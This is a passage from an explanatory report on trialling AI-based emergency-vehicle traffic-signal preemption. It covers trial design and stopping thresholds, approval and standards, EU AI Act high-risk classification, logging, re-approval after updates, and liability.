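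While the trial covers only a few junctions, the city can choose at random each day between the learned timing and the fixed check-in point. Every emergency vehicle still gets preemption, and changes in weather or traffic affect both methods about equally. If trip times along the road have a standard deviation of 90 seconds, the city needs about 560 trips with each method for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-second saving. At ten trips a day, the comparison would take nearly four months.

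The city should write down the conditions for stopping before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Suitable conditions might be:

- Stop the software everywhere after a green for the wrong road, a shortened yellow or all-red, interference with a train's request, or a crash in which preemption may have played a part.
- Pause it at a junction if 10 of the last 100 greens were late, or if a side-street queue reaches the next junction.
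- Add no new junctions while logs are missing for more than 1% of trips.

Even a good system will have some late greens, so the threshold for them must be calculated. If conventional preemption is late 5% of the time and the new software is no worse, a batch of 100 approaches has about a 3% chance of containing ten or more late greens. If the software is late 15% of the time, the chance is about 94%. A stricter threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

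Stopping a trial should return the junctions to conventional preemption, so that crews still get green lights. A named official should be able to order the stop at any hour without first consulting the vendor.

Normal, Illinois, approved a small trial in July 2026. According to WJBC's *Normal to pilot a program allowing emergency vehicles to turn red* (2026), about six of the town's 65 signals will get the equipment, and officials may extend it across the town if they consider the trial a success after three to six months. They do not expect so few junctions to cut response times noticeably. That is realistic, but it leaves the town without an obvious measure of success, and the WJBC article mentions no conditions for stopping the trial. Delay at each equipped junction would be a better measure than response time for the whole trip.

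### Who approves the system

In the United States, the road authority that owns the signals decides whether to connect preemption to them, so one route can involve several authorities. Officials said that expanding preemption in the town of Normal, Illinois, would be harder because it shares some roads with neighbouring Bloomington and the state transport department. The Federal Highway Administration recommends involving everyone affected from the start, including the fire, ambulance and police services, traffic engineers and the city's risk managers. It also recommends making one agency responsible for maintenance.

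Equipment has to meet separate technical standards. In the United States, NEMA TS 2 covers the electrical and environmental requirements for controller cabinets and their conflict monitors, while the NTCIP standards cover communication with the controller. In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers. These standards help ensure that a cabinet works in the heat and that its signals do not show conflicting greens, but they do not test whether a trained model chooses the right route or the right time to change the signals, so the road authority has to ask for that evidence itself.

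### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in managing road traffic and software used to dispatch emergency services. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk road-traffic and emergency-dispatch systems | 2 December 2027 |
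| High-risk AI in products covered by certain EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The high-risk systems listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and control systems that can prioritise some road users over others. The Commission notes that a malfunction in the second kind could obstruct ambulances. An analytics platform that does not itself trigger changes falls outside the high-risk class. An advice-only trial may still be high-risk, because the classification depends on the software's intended purpose, which in this case is to control the lights eventually.

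Under the draft, traffic software is high-risk only if the country has formally identified the road authority or operator using it as a critical entity. The same product could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. Vendors may not know which buyers are critical entities, because those entities do not have to disclose their status. The Commission points out that a buyer can require compliance in the contract without revealing its status. Other buyers could ask for the same, since the danger at a junction does not depend on the buyer's legal status.

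The argument for treating routing and signal-priority software as a safety component is strong, even if a vendor claims that it only improves traffic flow. The July regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but not if its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidelines allow assessors to consider a backup system, which could include the signal controller, but a controller that enforces every yellow and all-red will still accept a request for the wrong road. The guidelines are non-binding, however, and were drafted before the July amendments.

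The rules for emergency dispatch do not depend on critical-entity status. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's list of examples, classifies software that grades calls to the European emergency number 112 and routes responders as high-risk. A tool that alerts a human call-taker to life-threatening calls is also high-risk, but one that only transcribes calls is not. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a system does not leave the high-risk class just because a human makes the final decision.

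A product that grades emergency calls, chooses routes and requests green lights can be classed as high-risk because of the grading alone. It is less clear whether software that only chooses streets for an ambulance already on its way is high-risk, because this may not count as dispatching. Keeping call-grading in a separate product would make the legal position clearer and let the city test each part on its own.

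### Logs and incident reports

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Cities elsewhere need similar records to learn whether their systems work. For each preemption, the log should include:

- the vehicle's identity, position and call grade;
- the software and map versions;
- when the software sent the request, and whether the controller accepted it;
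- every change of lights, with any pedestrian interval in progress;
- when the vehicle crossed the stop line and cleared the junction;
- any command that a filter, check or controller rejected.

All the clocks must agree, because if the vehicle's clock is three seconds ahead of the signal controller's, a log can show the ambulance entering on red when it entered on green.

A log of requests omits any that never arrived, so engineers should compare it with dispatch records and vehicle positions. If an ambulance on an emergency call passed eight equipped junctions but the log shows only seven requests, the junction with no logged request needs checking. Routine comparison would answer the question raised in Michigan about how many installations work. In Belgium, according to Smets, a central monitor already checks how long priority messages take and how many the system rejects.

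Incident reports should cover near misses as well as crashes, and anyone who sees a problem should know where to report it. A crew may notice that a light turned green late, a traffic operator may notice a blocked side street, and a pedestrian may be the only person who knows that the crossing time was too short. The vendor should also have to tell its other customers about dangerous faults, since their cities may be running the same software.

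### Approval after an update

A software update can invalidate earlier test results. If a vendor retrains its model every 90 days, a city with 500 preemptions a day collects only 45,000 runs on each version. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate can only be shown to be below one in 15,000. This is another reason to keep the controller's limits and the independent check separate from the model, so that evidence about them remains valid when the model changes.

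The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. A new label on the operator's screen needs little retesting. A map correction needs a test drive through the affected junctions. A retrained model should go through the full simulation test set again, run in advice-only mode, and then be introduced at a few junctions before the rest. The city must also be able to restore the previous version quickly.

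Cloud software makes this harder to enforce because a vendor may be able to update it remotely. The contract should therefore require the city's approval for changes to the model, maps or timing rules, except for urgent security fixes. According to Firehouse, the cloud contract in Harris County, Texas, covers 437 junctions for 12 years. The software may change substantially in that time.

A significant design change can bring an older system under the EU AI Act before the 2030 deadline. A substantial modification to an assessed high-risk system requires a new assessment. Vendors and cities should agree in advance which updates count as either kind of change, because they may disagree once a new version is ready.

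### Who is liable

Crashes involving emergency vehicles can be expensive for a city even without automated signals. In 1989, Bloomington, Illinois, reached a tentative settlement of nearly $5 million with an 18-year-old woman partially paralysed in a crash between a pickup truck and a fire department ambulance, according to a newspaper report quoted in IAED Journal.

Preemption adds parties who might be at fault in a collision. If the wrong road gets a green light and two cars collide, the vendor may have written faulty software, the city may have approved a misaligned map, or a technician may have connected the wrong input. The crew's conduct matters too. Belgian law, for example, lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light only if its warning signals are on, it has first stopped completely, and crossing is safe. A crew that ignored those conditions could not blame a collision entirely on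 a green light that came late.

How a court would divide the blame depends on local law, including how far it lets people sue public bodies. The city and the vendor can settle some questions beforehand in their contract, such as who pays for a software fault, who insures the trial and who may see the model's records, but the contract cannot take away an injured person's right to sue.

Detailed logs may be used against a city in court, especially if they show that officials knew about repeated late green lights and did nothing. That gives a city a reason to record less. But without logs, it could not show that its system had worked, as investigators did after the police crash described earlier, and it might not discover a fault until someone was hurt. A city should therefore decide before the road trial how long to keep the logs and who must act on them, and it should preserve the relevant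 logs immediately after any crash.
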